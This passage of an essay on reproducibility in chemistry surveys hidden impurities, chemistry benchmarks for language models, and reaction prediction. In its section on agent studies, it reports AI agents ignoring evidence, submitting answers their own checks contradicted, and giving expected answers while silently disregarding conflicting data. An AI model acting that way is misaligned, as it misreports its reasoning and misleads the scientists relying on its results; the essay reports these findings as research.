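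The regress did not arise with the TEA laser, because everyone could see whether a laser worked. Synthetic chemists are usually in the same position, since an NMR spectrum shows whether the expected product is in the flask. The regress appears when they argue about why a reaction works. A seminar at the University of Illinois, *Catalytic Impurities in Organometallic Reactions* (Albritton, 2024), describes a dispute over whether gold can catalyse the Sonogashira reaction, which joins an alkyne to an aromatic ring and normally requires palladium. One group reported in 2006 that it could. In 2010 another group failed to reproduce the results, calculated that a key step had an energy barrier above 31 kcal/mol, and pointed out that most gold compounds contain traces of palladium. The first group replied that prolonged heating may turn the gold into tiny particles, that the barrier is lower on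 clusters of gold, and that the palladium in their catalyst was inactive. If they were right, the critics had tested the wrong form of gold.

Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a tension between Collins's ideas of tacit knowledge and the experimenter's regress. Tacit knowledge implies that some people really can do an experiment and others can't, whereas the regress suggests that scientists in a dispute have to settle between themselves who counts as competent. In practice, scientists have other evidence to go on. The Glasgow physicists kept believing the Russian results through months of failure because they had watched their visitor work and trusted him. Chemists can also change one ingredient at a time, which has settled several arguments about catalysts.

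### How often checked procedures fail

*Organic Syntheses*, the journal that published the amide procedure, has the best records of how often competent chemists fail to repeat each other's work. It accepts an article only if every reaction succeeds at least twice in an editor's laboratory (ACS Division of Organic Chemistry, *Organic Syntheses*). Bergman and Danheiser report in *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (2016) that the journal rejected 7.5% of submitted articles between 2010 and 2016 because an editor's laboratory could not get reasonably close to the reported yield or selectivity. The historical range is 3–12%, according to Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013).

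These articles should be unusually easy to repeat, because the authors know that someone will check their work, have to write in exceptional detail, and help the editor if problems arise. Depth-First adds that the board screens submissions before checking begins, so the procedures are probably among the best that organic chemists have. The failure rate for ordinary papers is presumably higher, but nobody has measured it in the same way.

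However, 7.5% is the rate for whole articles, and many articles contain several reactions. If a typical article had three reactions, and each failed independently, a failure rate of about 2.6% per reaction would produce the 7.5%. Most of these failures are also partial. Bergman and Danheiser write that chemists rarely fail completely to repeat a published result, and more often get a different yield. Even a large difference in yield does not always lead to rejection, as the boron catalyst procedure shows.

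The figure does not show how much of the trouble comes from tacit knowledge, because Bergman and Danheiser do not break the failures down by cause. They believe that most reproducibility problems in chemistry involve results that the original chemists did obtain, which is consistent with missing skills or hidden variables. But they also mention that some chemists report only their best yield, in which case an honest repetition of the procedure will usually give a lower one.

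### Impurities that did the work

Chemists have sometimes found the hidden variable. In the late 1950s, several noticed that reactions they used to make organolithium compounds had suddenly stopped working. Albritton recounts that a supplier had recently begun to sell purer lithium. The older metal contained about 0.05% sodium and the new metal less than 0.005%, and the reactions needed the sodium. When chemists added about 1% sodium, the reactions worked again. Even an accurate written procedure would not have mentioned sodium, because nobody had knowingly added any.

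Zinc caused similar trouble. Distilled zinc from Japan contained about 0.05% lead, while American zinc, made by electrolysis, contained no detectable lead. One reaction that turns an ester into an alkene needed the lead, and an *Organic Syntheses* checker was among those who ran into the difference. Lead hinders the Simmons–Smith reaction, which also uses zinc, though chemists don't fully understand why. An instruction to use the purest zinc available would therefore suit the Simmons–Smith reaction but not the ester reaction.

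Suzuki coupling joins two aromatic rings and almost always relies on palladium, which chemists would like to replace because it is expensive and toxic. In 2003 two chemists reported a version that used no transition metal. They had checked for palladium with an instrument that could detect 0.1 parts per million and found none. Two years later, one of them and several colleagues used a more sensitive method and found 20–50 parts per billion in the sodium carbonate solution used in the reaction. This was at most half the first instrument's detection limit, but it was enough to catalyse the reaction.

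A more elaborate case began in early 2021, when a Chinese team reported that a simple amine could catalyse the coupling. The team had sensibly checked for palladium. The amine remained active after treatment with a material that captures the metal, and analysis found less than one part per billion of it. Avanthay, Bedford and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying palladium culprits in amine catalysis*, repeated the work in several university and industrial laboratories. The coupling did work with amine made by the published method, but the amine was not the catalyst.

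The chemists had used palladium to make the amine, and some of it had stayed behind in a tough compound. This compound passed through the purification column almost together with the amine, reacted only slowly with the capturing material, and resisted the acid treatment meant to break the sample down for analysis. With a harsher treatment, Avanthay and colleagues measured 7,500 micrograms of palladium per gram, or 0.75% of the sample. The purification had made the problem worse, because chloride from the silica in the column converted part of the compound into a more active form.

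A control experiment settled the question. Avanthay and colleagues made the same amine by two routes that used copper or iron instead of palladium, and neither sample catalysed the coupling. The amine made with palladium also stopped working once they had recrystallised it. The case also bears on how far calculation can be trusted, because the original team had published a computed mechanism for catalysis by the amine, which included a compound containing a carbon–potassium bond. Avanthay and colleagues calculated that a neighbouring part of the same structure would destroy this compound almost at once. They also found that adding water improved the reaction, which was inconsistent with the proposed mechanism. The original team had therefore computed a mechanism for catalysis that wasn't happening, and a second calculation helped to expose the mistake.

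Chemists now routinely suspect their equipment as well as their reagents. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Use of base metals in Suzuki coupling*, a guide for industrial chemists, warns that traces of palladium left on equipment can produce an active catalyst. Albritton describes a 2024 study in which a supposedly catalyst-free reaction still worked with new glassware, new stirring bars and very pure reagents. The chemists detected iron and copper only after combining the reagents in the vessel, and traces of iron reproduced the activity. Such suspicion isn't always justified, though. A coupling reported in 2010 with no metal catalyst still worked with purified reagents, with new glassware and in other laboratories, and its discoverers concluded that it did not need a metal catalyst.

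### What better records and machine learning could capture

An optimist about AI can reply that people could write down much of this knowledge if they tried, which is convincing for relational knowledge. Scientific American describes how the standard format of chemistry papers leaves out small tweaks that a reaction often needs, and mentions as a partial remedy a journal that publishes videos of experiments. Video shows habits that the chemist would not think to mention, which may be why novices in one trial preferred it to chatbots. Automation exposes more of these habits, because a robot skips any step that nobody has programmed.

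Collins also proposes that papers state how many attempts the first success took and how many a new sample takes now, so that readers know how long to persevere. Bergman and Danheiser suggest that before publication a colleague with no experience of the reaction should repeat an example using only the written instructions. This directly tests whether the instructions leave out relational knowledge. A laboratory could run the same test by having an AI system read the instructions and direct a robot to carry them out.

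The reply also applies to somatic knowledge, at least in principle. Polanyi worked out that to correct a lean, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. No human can ride by calculating this, but Collins points out that a robot with faster reactions might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, objects that a robot's success does not change what the human cyclist knows. That is a fair point about human knowledge, but it does little to support doubts that machines can do chemistry, because a machine only needs to perform the task.

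Machine learning strengthens the reply because it doesn't require a formula. One of Polanyi's examples of knowledge that people cannot put into words was recognising a familiar face, and phones now do this with software trained on examples. Learning to swirl a separating funnel could work the same way, but the training data would have to include forces, movements and the resulting emulsions. Chemistry papers contain almost none of this data, so someone would have to collect it at the bench.

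Collins expected machines to fail at collective knowledge, and this part of his argument has held up less well. Language models learned to write fluent English from examples, although nobody has written out complete rules for using it, so machines can sometimes learn what people can't make explicit. Collins may still be right that nobody can write out complete rules for when toluene counts as dry, but a model trained on thousands of procedures can probably interpret "dry" reasonably well in most of them. It would be less reliable where the meaning depends on local experience, for example in a laboratory that has started to distil its toluene after a run of failures and hasn't told anyone outside.

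None of this deals with the sodium in the lithium. The article on Collins points out that early laser builders copied a short electrical lead without realising that its length mattered, so it is odd to say they had knowledge of it, tacit or otherwise. Similarly, no chemist in 1955 had a skill involving sodium that a camera could have recorded. Finding such a variable requires chemical analysis, and the amine case shows that even this can miss it if the sample preparation is too gentle.

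Reading can at least help a chemist suspect the right cause. Chemistry World's *The curious incident of the catalytic amine that never was* reports that Robin Bedford, one of the chemists who refuted the claim, heard about it within hours and immediately thought "that's nonsense, that's palladium". His guess drew on a long history of false alarms, much of it in print, so a model trained on that literature might have produced the same guess. To prove it, someone still had to make the amine again without palladium.

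## Tests on questions, images and simulated experiments

A model that has read the chemical literature should at least be able to answer questions about it. Researchers have tested this ability much more often than laboratory skills, because the questions are easy to write and a computer can mark the answers. The tests range from exam questions to simulated laboratories in which an agent (a language model that can use tools over many steps) decides what to measure next. Nearly all the published scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the best current models would probably do better.

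### Questions about molecules

Mirza and colleagues (2025) compared models with human chemists in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models*. Their test, ChemBench, has more than 2,700 questions. On average, the best models of 2024 outscored the best chemists who took part. The same models got some basic questions wrong, and their stated confidence was often too high.

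Models can answer many exam questions from memory, so *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, a test that requires working with molecular structures. A program generated its 816 questions, and the models had to write their own answers without chemistry software. In mid-2025, three reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, got 50–57% right, while models without this training got 3–7%.

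The reasoning models did best on a task that requires little chemistry. Each question lists seven molecules with different halogen atoms at three positions on a ring, gives a score for each, and asks for the score of an eighth. The score is the sum of arbitrary numbers, one for each atom in each position, so the problem is a set of simultaneous equations. All the reasoning models got 95–100% of these questions right. OpenAI's o3-mini got 56% right when predicting the products of common reactions. The reasoning models got 29–44% right when writing molecules' systematic names, which earlier models almost never managed.

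Language models also had trouble with notation. In SMILES, benzylamine can be written as NCc1ccccc1 or c1ccccc1CN, and a chemist would draw the same molecule from both. When Runcie and colleagues asked o3-mini how many bonds separated two atoms, its accuracy fell by about 40% when the atoms were listed in random order instead of the standard order. The model apparently relied partly on patterns in the text.

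The ChemIQ task closest to laboratory work was identifying molecules from computer-simulated NMR data. For molecules with up to ten non-hydrogen atoms, the reasoning models found the right structure 73–94% of the time, compared with 20–30% for the other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best reasoning model, solved only 10 of 50 problems with larger molecules, even though these came with more detailed spectra. The amide from *Organic Syntheses* has 19 non-hydrogen atoms, so it would be among the larger molecules.

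The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published ChemIQ scores. Given GPT-6 Astra's success with physics calculations, they would probably score far above 57%, and the simpler tasks may no longer be difficult for them.

### Where mathematics and chemistry scores rise together

Reasoning training relies heavily on mathematics and code, so the ChemIQ results are evidence that some of the skill carries over. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of finding features in molecular structures, supports this. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B correctly answered 20% of the questions about a molecule's composition at its lowest reasoning setting and 77% at its highest. On questions related to synthesis, its score rose from 7% to 21%. ChemLLM and LlaSMol, two smaller models built for chemistry, scored below 6% in every category.

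The improvement is not automatic. *Beyond Chemical QA* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) treats chemistry a little like arithmetic, with operations such as adding, deleting or replacing a group of atoms. Its test, ChemCoTBench, has 1,495 problems that build from these operations to predicting reactions. The table shows how often models correctly named the main product of a reaction.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
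|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% (GPT-4o) | 52% (o3-mini) |
| DeepSeek | 36% (V3) | 48% (R1) |
| Alibaba (Qwen3, 235 billion parameters) | 4% | 3% |
| Nvidia (Llama-Nemotron, 49 billion parameters) | 4% | 9% |

The Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron models reason well about mathematics and code, but reasoning gave them little or no help here. Li, Cao and colleagues blame a shortage of chemistry in the models' reasoning training. They also tested small models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. These had improved at mathematics and code but hardly at all at chemistry. When the researchers instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked chemistry examples, its success rate at adding a group to a molecule rose from 15% to 40%. This fits the MiST experiments, in which reinforcement learning did not help until the model knew some chemistry.

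Even the best models did badly on some tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 72% of main products but named the recorded starting materials for only 20% of targets. The 20% figure probably understates its ability, because there are often several sensible ways to make a molecule and only the recorded one counted as correct.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, ran a more controlled experiment than these comparisons of finished models. They trained two small models on about 462,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on SCIREAS, a collection of questions from ten existing science tests. One model's score rose from 37.1% to 42.0% and the other's from 31.3% to 35.5%. Training on science and engineering questions instead gave slightly smaller gains. SCIREAS covers many sciences and includes some mathematics,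 so part of the gain may be unrelated to science, but both models also improved on GPQA's science questions.

Next they separated the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning. They extracted general facts from DeepSeek-R1's working on each question, removed anything specific to the question, and gave the facts to the small models. On GPQA, the first model got 35.3% with no help, 39.5% after mathematical training, 47.2% with the facts but no extra training, and 53.5% with both. The facts helped more than the mathematical training, and the two together helped most. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of knowledge, because a stronger model had already worked out which facts mattered.

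Mathematical training seems to have helped by making the model better at bringing up relevant facts it already had. In a further test, the trained model knew those facts no better than the original when asked directly, but the original gave better answers when it received facts taken from the trained model's working. The training had mixed results on LabBench, a test of practical knowledge for biology research, where one model fell from 32.4% to 30.2% and the other rose from 33.6% to 34.8%.

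Together these studies make a good case for partial transfer to explaining chemistry, as long as the model has already learned enough of it.

### Laboratory photographs and whole synthesis routes

*Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) describes MaCBench, a benchmark of questions about images, including images of laboratory equipment, safety conditions and spectra. The models of 2024 averaged 77% on naming equipment but only 46% on spotting hazards. Naming a flask only requires recognising it, whereas spotting a hazard requires a model to work out how the things in the picture could interact, or to detect that something is missing.

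Models show a similar gap between answering a question about synthesis and planning a whole synthesis. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,125 questions covering 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. It also included eight projects in which a model proposed something, received a computed result and tried again. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 85% on retrosynthesis questions but 23% on identifying structures from NMR data. No model scored above 60% on chemistry overall, although GPT-5 got 86% on the hardest part of GPQA.

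High scores on the retrosynthesis questions didn't lead to good routes. When a model had to propose a complete route from purchasable materials to a target, software often rejected its molecules or reactions as invalid. None of the language models outperformed older programs built for retrosynthesis. The best language model was GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training. GPT-5 did worse mainly because it wrote more invalid SMILES strings in the middle of a route, which are notation errors that a simple checking tool might catch. Errors also accumulate over a route. If GPT-5 chose each step correctly 85% of the time, it would get every step of a five-step route right only 44% of the time.

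Question scores could also understate a model's ability. All the models did poorly on questions about metal complexes, such as predicting oxidation states. But when Song and colleagues asked them to search 1.37 million complexes for the one whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field, three models found it within 100 suggestions. A model can evidently use feedback to find a good answer without knowing much about why it is good. The feedback here was a calculated value, which is quick to obtain and free of the noise in a real measurement.

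The study also weakens the case for transfer. DeepSeek-R1 beat its non-reasoning counterpart on most scenarios. But GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, and was clearly worse on eight scenarios, even though newer models had been setting records in mathematics and code.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

Most of these tests give a model all the information at once. In a laboratory, chemists choose what to measure and have to change their minds when a result doesn't fit. The most detailed study of whether AI agents do this is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García and colleagues, April 2026), from the groups of N. M. Anoop Krishnan at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi and Kevin Jablonka at Friedrich Schiller University Jena. The researchers ran agents more than 25,000 times on eight kinds of task.

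In one task, a standard exercise for chemistry students, the agent receives a solution and must identify the metal ions in it. It can add reagents, look for coloured precipitates, measure the acidity or hold a sample in a flame. A program calculates the results from thermodynamic data, and the sample runs out if the agent wastes it. In other tasks, the agent identifies a molecule from spectra, plans a synthesis within a budget, works out the resistors in a hidden circuit, or sets up a computer simulation. Only one task uses real equipment, an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it.

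The models were GPT-4o in its August 2024 version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each ran in two simple scaffolds, which are programs that pass a model's requests to its tools. One scaffold also prompted the model to write out its reasoning before each action, and the table shows average scores with the other. For tasks with several levels, the first figure is for the easiest level and the second is for the hardest.

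| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a molecule on a surface for a simulation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plan a synthesis | 88%, 38% | 85%, 12% | 78%, 3% |
| Operate the microscope | 100%, 0% | 20%, 0% | 20%, 40% |
| Work out a hidden circuit | 73% | 0% | 47% |
| Identify metal ions | 56%, 22% | 6%, 0% | 16%, 2% |
| Identify a molecule from spectra | 25%, 23% | 6%, 3% | 6%, 7% |

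The microscope scores appear to come from very few runs, which may explain why GPT-OSS-120B did better at the hardest level. Elsewhere, agents did well when the task had a known sequence of steps and badly when they had to form and test an explanation.

The circuit task needs logic and mathematics but hardly any scientific knowledge, so comparing it with the chemistry tasks gives a rough check on whether those skills transfer. The three models ranked in the same order on the circuit as on the easier metal-ion problems. But GPT-4o, which never solved the circuit, planned simple syntheses about as well as Claude. Deductive skill seems to matter more for interpreting experiments than for planning simple syntheses, although three models are too few to establish this.

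### How the agents handled evidence

The study's best-known figures describe how the agents worked, whether or not they got the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each hypothesis, test, observation and judgement in a sample of runs, then drew links between them. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the sample size as 619 runs, while the paper's appendix gives 626. In 68% of the runs, the agent collected some evidence that it never used. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested. In 26%, it changed a hypothesis because evidence contradicted it.

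In one run, Claude obtained a list of 20 possible structures for an unknown molecule, including the correct one, but then guessed structures one at a time without going back to the list. In another, Claude suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal for six hydrogens where the data had three, and Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, dismissing the mismatch as an error in the simulation.

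The 53% refers to claims that the agent never followed up with a test. Some of these had evidence behind them, although Science News describes them as claims without any supporting evidence. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea, so it doesn't mean that agents dismissed contradictory evidence the other 74% of the time. Depending on the model, the agent left a contradiction unresolved in 8–24% of runs.

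The 68% may also be too high. It counts any run with at least one unused observation, so longer runs are more likely to qualify. It also depends on missing links, and the labelling model was instructed to leave out any link it was uncertain about. An agent that used a result without writing about it could therefore appear to have ignored it. Three experts checked the labels on 25 runs and agreed with about 96% of them, but it is easier to confirm a recorded link than to notice a missing one. The study also doesn't compare the agents with human chemists, who surely leave some observations unused too.

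The individual models' results support this caution. Claude ignored evidence in 81% of its runs and GPT-OSS-120B in only 35%, yet Claude was much better at the tasks. Claude made more tool calls, so it had more evidence to ignore. Success was more closely associated with revising hypotheses, which Claude did in 41% of runs, GPT-4o in 21% and GPT-OSS-120B in 13%. Another passage in the appendix gives quite different rates for Claude and GPT-4o, so the exact values are less certain than the general pattern.

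An experiment on the agents avoids most of these problems because it measures how often they succeed instead of relying on labels. Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run and let the agent continue from there. In tasks with a known sequence of steps, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve the results. In identifying ions or molecules, the agent improved only if it received nearly the whole solution. When given most of a failed run instead, the agents seldom recovered from the mistaken reasoning, and their success rate fell to 12% or less. They were also unreliable, with less than a 10% chance of solving the same identification problem four times in a row.

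### Whether newer models or better scaffolds fix this

The choice of model explained 41.4% of the variation in results that the statistical analysis could account for, and the choice of scaffold only 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' reasoning and that developers need to train models to reason scientifically. Their claim about scaffolds goes further than their evidence, because they tried only two basic ones.

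More elaborate scaffolds can at least change what an agent does. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026) describes an ordinary planning agent that spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. A stricter protocol made an agent state how strongly it believed each hypothesis and tie every change in belief to specific evidence. A scaffold in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026) tracks unresolved contradictions and uses them to suggest new hypotheses. Such records make errors easier to find, but an agent can fill in a record correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

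It is less clear whether reasoning training helps. One reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, was tested, although Science News says that none has been. But it was a poor example because 41% of its runs contained badly formatted responses that the scaffold did not repair.

The problem remained in October 2026. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested Claude agents on questions that they were supposed to answer from data, which were apparently biological. When the researchers removed the data that supported the official answer, the agents often reported that the remaining data did not support an answer, but gave the official one anyway and still received 77% of the credit. When the researchers reversed the data, the agents followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology, but in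 most of the runs where the agents kept the old answer, they never mentioned a conflict. A right answer from such an agent may come from memory, which would not help with a reaction that nobody has run before.

### The stages these tests reach

| Test | Release dates of the models | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 2024 | Explaining |
| MaCBench | 2024 | Explaining, and interpreting data as part of confirming |
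| ChemIQ | 2024–2025 | Explaining, and interpreting simulated spectra |
| ChemCoTBench | 2024–2025 | Explaining and planning |
| SCIREAS | 2024–2025 | Mostly explaining |
| Song and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Explaining and planning, and interpreting spectra |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Planning and interpreting results, and executing on one instrument |

Only the microscope test involved executing, and the agent operated the microscope through software. No agent in these studies weighed out a reagent or purified a product. The tests with spectra cover only part of confirming, because the model receives tidy data for a single compound. A chemist also has to prepare the sample, record the spectrum and work out where any unexpected peak comes from.

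## Predicted reactions compared with what happened at the bench

Chemists planning new work need predictions about reactions that nobody has run, whereas the answer to a test question is already known. They find out which predictions were right by running the reactions. *An overview of reaction outcome prediction with physics-based and data-driven methods* (Joung, Casetti and colleagues, 2026) reviews physics-based methods, which calculate how the molecules should behave, and data-driven methods, which are trained on records of earlier reactions. Experiments have shown some predictions from both kinds of method to be wrong, for different reasons.

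### Calculating an outcome from physics

A quantum-chemical calculation starts from the positions of the atoms and works out the energy of their electrons. The chemist proposes a mechanism, the sequence of steps by which old bonds break and new ones form. A program finds the energy of each intermediate and transition state, and the chemist converts the energy barriers into rates. Chemists cannot solve the equations exactly for molecules of ordinary size, so they mostly use density functional theory (DFT), a family of approximations fast enough for molecules with dozens of atoms.

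The program can compare only the mechanisms it considers, and a great many are possible. In *Distilling System Complexity to Enable Unbiased and Predictive Computational Reaction Investigations*, Robidas and Legault (2025) counted 6,806,437 conceivable steps that form up to two bonds and break up to two in a system of just 23 atoms. Chemists observe only one of them. People discard nearly all the others by intuition, and Robidas and Legault write that such calculations nearly always need this kind of human guidance.

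Researchers built a program and tested it on 17 known reactions in which a gold catalyst rearranges a single molecule. They gave it only the starting molecule and the catalyst. The program used logic to rule out many steps before calculating anything. For example, the starting molecule is stable on its own, so the reaction can't begin with a step that involves only atoms the gold has left unchanged. In 10 cases the program closely reproduced the measured mixture of products, and in five more it found essentially the right network of steps.

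This good result suggests that careful reasoning can replace some chemical intuition, but the reactions were a favourable choice. Each involved one molecule and a catalyst, and Robidas and Legault picked gold partly because other chemists had already measured the products and side products well.

### Seven calculations that agreed with each other

The Morita–Baylis–Hillman reaction is harder to calculate because several molecules have to meet in a solvent. It joins an aldehyde to a molecule with a reactive double bond, such as methyl acrylate. A catalyst called DABCO attaches to the acrylate, and the combination attacks the aldehyde. A hydrogen ion then leaves one of the carbon atoms, and the DABCO detaches.

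Chemists disagreed about how the proton leaves the carbon in the Morita Baylis−Hillman reaction. One proposal was that an alcohol molecule acts as a shuttle, taking the proton from the carbon while passing another to a nearby oxygen atom. Eleven computational papers had studied the reaction, and all seven that examined this question supported the shuttle. Plata and Singleton tested the proposal by experiment in their 2015 paper, *A Case Study of the Mechanism of Alcohol-Mediated Morita Baylis−Hillman Reactions*.

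The chemists first ran the reaction in methanol whose hydrogen atoms they had replaced with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. If a proton from the alcohol were moving during the slowest step, the heavier atom would normally slow the reaction, but the initial rate hardly changed. They then made a close relative of the intermediate that loses the proton, and a version in which a methyl group covered the oxygen so that no proton shuttle could reach it. Each compound was a mixture of two forms, which reacted with rate constants of 70 and 180 M⁻¹s⁻¹ when the oxygen was free and 50 and 210 M⁻¹s⁻¹ when it was covered. Since blocking the shuttle made almost no difference, the reaction can't depend on it. The results fit a more ordinary mechanism, in which the oxygen first picks up a proton from the methanol and a methoxide ion then removes the one on the carbon.

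Plata and Singleton also worked out most of the reaction's energies from their measurements and compared them with calculated values. The measured barrier for the slowest step was 21.2 kcal/mol. One very common DFT method gave 44.9, which would make the step about 10¹⁷ times too slow. Another popular method, with a standard adjustment for entropy, gave a barrier 24.2 kcal/mol too low. Predictions for this barrier spanned 48 kcal/mol, or 35 powers of ten in the rate. Every method they tried was wrong by more than 7 kcal/mol somewhere in the mechanism, and an error of that size changes a rate or an equilibrium by a factor of more than 100,000.

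Correcting for weak attractions between molecules lowered the figure of 44.9 to 24.0, which is close to the measurement. But the same correction, combined with a newer model of the solvent, made the other method's errors larger. Without the experiment, a chemist could not have known which version to believe. Even enormous errors went unnoticed in some published studies. One paper on a related reaction reported a calculated barrier of 63.2 kcal/mol and described its results as "in good agreement" with experiment, although a barrier that high would make the reaction about 10³⁰ times slower than it really is.

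The seven studies agreed largely because they shared a weakness. The ordinary mechanism goes through a free methoxide ion, which the surrounding methanol molecules stabilise strongly. Most calculations replace those molecules with a uniform medium, which makes the ion's calculated energy far too high. The shuttle mechanism avoids the ion, so it looked more favourable by comparison. The programs correctly solved equations that did not describe real methanol. Better mathematics could help by making it practical to include more solvent molecules, provided that somebody realises they matter.

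A later paper, *Mechanism and reactivity in the Morita–Baylis–Hillman reaction*, accepts that the earlier calculations failed but argues that Plata and Singleton were too pessimistic about calculation in general. Using the best available methods for the electrons, the solvent and the entropy, its results agreed with experiment to within the expected 1–5 kcal/mol. That is a great improvement, but at room temperature an error of that size still changes a calculated rate by a factor of between 5 and about 4,600. The chemists also already knew the experimental result, so they were not predicting it.

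The later paper counts reactions like this one among the hardest to calculate. Plata and Singleton thought this one no harder than many other reactions in solution, but they warned against judging every computational study by it. They also found calculations useful for interpreting their measurements. Even a rough measurement of the overall rate would have ruled out the two worst methods. *Making a bad calculation* (Winter, 2015) draws a similar lesson and recommends taking precautions rather than giving up calculation.

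### Learning an outcome from records

A data-driven model doesn't need a mechanism to predict how a reaction will turn out. Its developers train it on thousands or millions of recorded reactions, and it learns which starting materials tend to go with which results. It may predict the product, the yield, or only whether a reaction will work at all, which chemists call its feasibility.

MIT's *A new generative AI approach to predicting chemical reactions* describes a model trained on more than a million reactions from US patents. Its developers represented molecules in a way that tracks every atom and electron, so the model can't create or destroy matter. This prevents one type of absurd answer, but it doesn't show that the predicted product will form, because countless other arrangements of the same atoms would also balance. The patents lack certain metals and some kinds of catalytic reaction,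 and one of the developers, Connor Coley, calls the system a proof of concept.

Models do much better when their data comes from one planned set of experiments. *Towards global reaction feasibility and robustness prediction with high throughput data* reports 11,669 different couplings of acids with amines, the same type of reaction as the amide synthesis from *Organic Syntheses*. A robotic platform ran them in 156 working hours. A model trained on the results was 89.48% accurate at predicting whether a reaction was feasible.

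*onepot CORE* (Tyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure for the same reaction type. The company onepot's model for amide coupling was only 55% accurate when it relied on data from elsewhere, before the company added its own experiments. Half of the test reactions had worked and half had failed, so guessing would have scored 50%. The two studies used different test reactions, which probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it. Models that predict percentage yields likewise fit well within a designed dataset but poorly on yields collected from papers and patents.

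One reason for the good fits is that designed datasets can be easy to predict. Suppose a robot combines 100 acids with 100 amines, and a researcher hides a random tenth of the 10,000 results to use as a test. The training data still include about 90 reactions for each acid. If an acid failed with 85 of those 90 amines, it will probably fail with the next one too, and a model can learn this pattern without any information about why the acid is unreactive. The test score is therefore a poor measure of how well the model would predict reactions of an acid that the robot never used.

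Tyrin and colleagues sorted their reactions into three groups. In the easiest, the model had already seen both starting materials in the same type of reaction. In the next it had seen one of them, and in the hardest it had seen neither. Medicinal chemists often work in the hardest group, because a new drug has to be a new molecule. Reading more papers doesn't necessarily help, since ten thousand acids and ten thousand amines could form 100 million amides, and even 11,669 reactions would cover only about 0.01% of them.

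### Failures that nobody published

The published record also overstates how often reactions work. Robidas and Legault point out that chemists seldom report failed reactions and often don't identify or measure side products. Suppose chemists attempt 100 reactions of some type and 60 work. If they publish 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, the literature will contain 54 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of about 93%.

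| | Attempted | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Worked | 60 | 54 |
| Failed | 40 | 4 |
| Success rate | 60% | 93% |

A model trained on the published reactions would expect this type to work 93% of the time. In general, if s is the true success rate, and p and q are the chances that chemists publish a success and a failure, then

published success rate = sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

The distortion is greatest for the least reliable reactions. With the same publishing habits, a reaction that really works 20% of the time appears to work 69% of the time, so in print it looks better than the first reaction really is. The errors also build up over a route with several steps. A chemist who trusted the first reaction's apparent success rate of 93% would give five such steps a 70% chance of all working, when the true chance is about 8%.

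If nobody publishes failures, q is zero and every reaction appears to work every time. More data of the same kind won't correct this, and neither will better reasoning, although wide reading may give a chemist or model grounds for suspicion. The publishing habits in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones because unpublished failures aren't counted.

Company notebooks contain many of the failures, but *Robust Out-of-Distribution Prediction of Buchwald-Hartwig Reactions* (Neves, Hao and Aikonen, 2025) describes industrial notebooks as inconsistent and noisy. The paper studies a reaction that joins an amine to an aromatic ring and is very common in drug research. A yield of zero could mean that the molecules don't react, that the catalyst had degraded, that the product stuck to the column, or that the chemist gave up and moved to another project. A model would learn something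 different from each of these, and the notebook entry may not show which one happened.

Records of successful reactions are also less useful to a model when they omit conditions. If a record leaves out the order in which a chemist added the reagents, for instance, the model can't learn why two yields differ, just as it couldn't with the boron catalyst.

Even large companies lack enough suitable records. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* analyses 66,000 reactions from one organisation's small-scale experiments. According to the paper, machine learning is often unsuitable for choosing conditions because the relevant data is too scarce or not good enough. The analysis uses a simpler statistical method based on z-scores, which measure how far a result lies above or below the average.

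### Routes that work only on paper

Many retrosynthesis programs rely on templates, which are rules describing the pattern of atoms before and after a reaction. The template for amide coupling, for example, splits the target molecule at an amide bond into an acid and an amine. The program applies templates repeatedly until it reaches molecules that a supplier sells. The resulting route can obey every rule of bonding and use only familiar reactions, yet still contain a step that doesn't work in the lab.

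Tyrin and colleagues point out that starting materials can match a template without reacting. An acid group may be so crowded by its neighbours that the amine can't reach it. If the molecule contains a second amine, that one may react first and give the wrong amide. In other cases the product forms, but the conditions of the next step destroy another part of it. A template that describes only the atoms around the new bond lacks the information needed to predict any of these problems.

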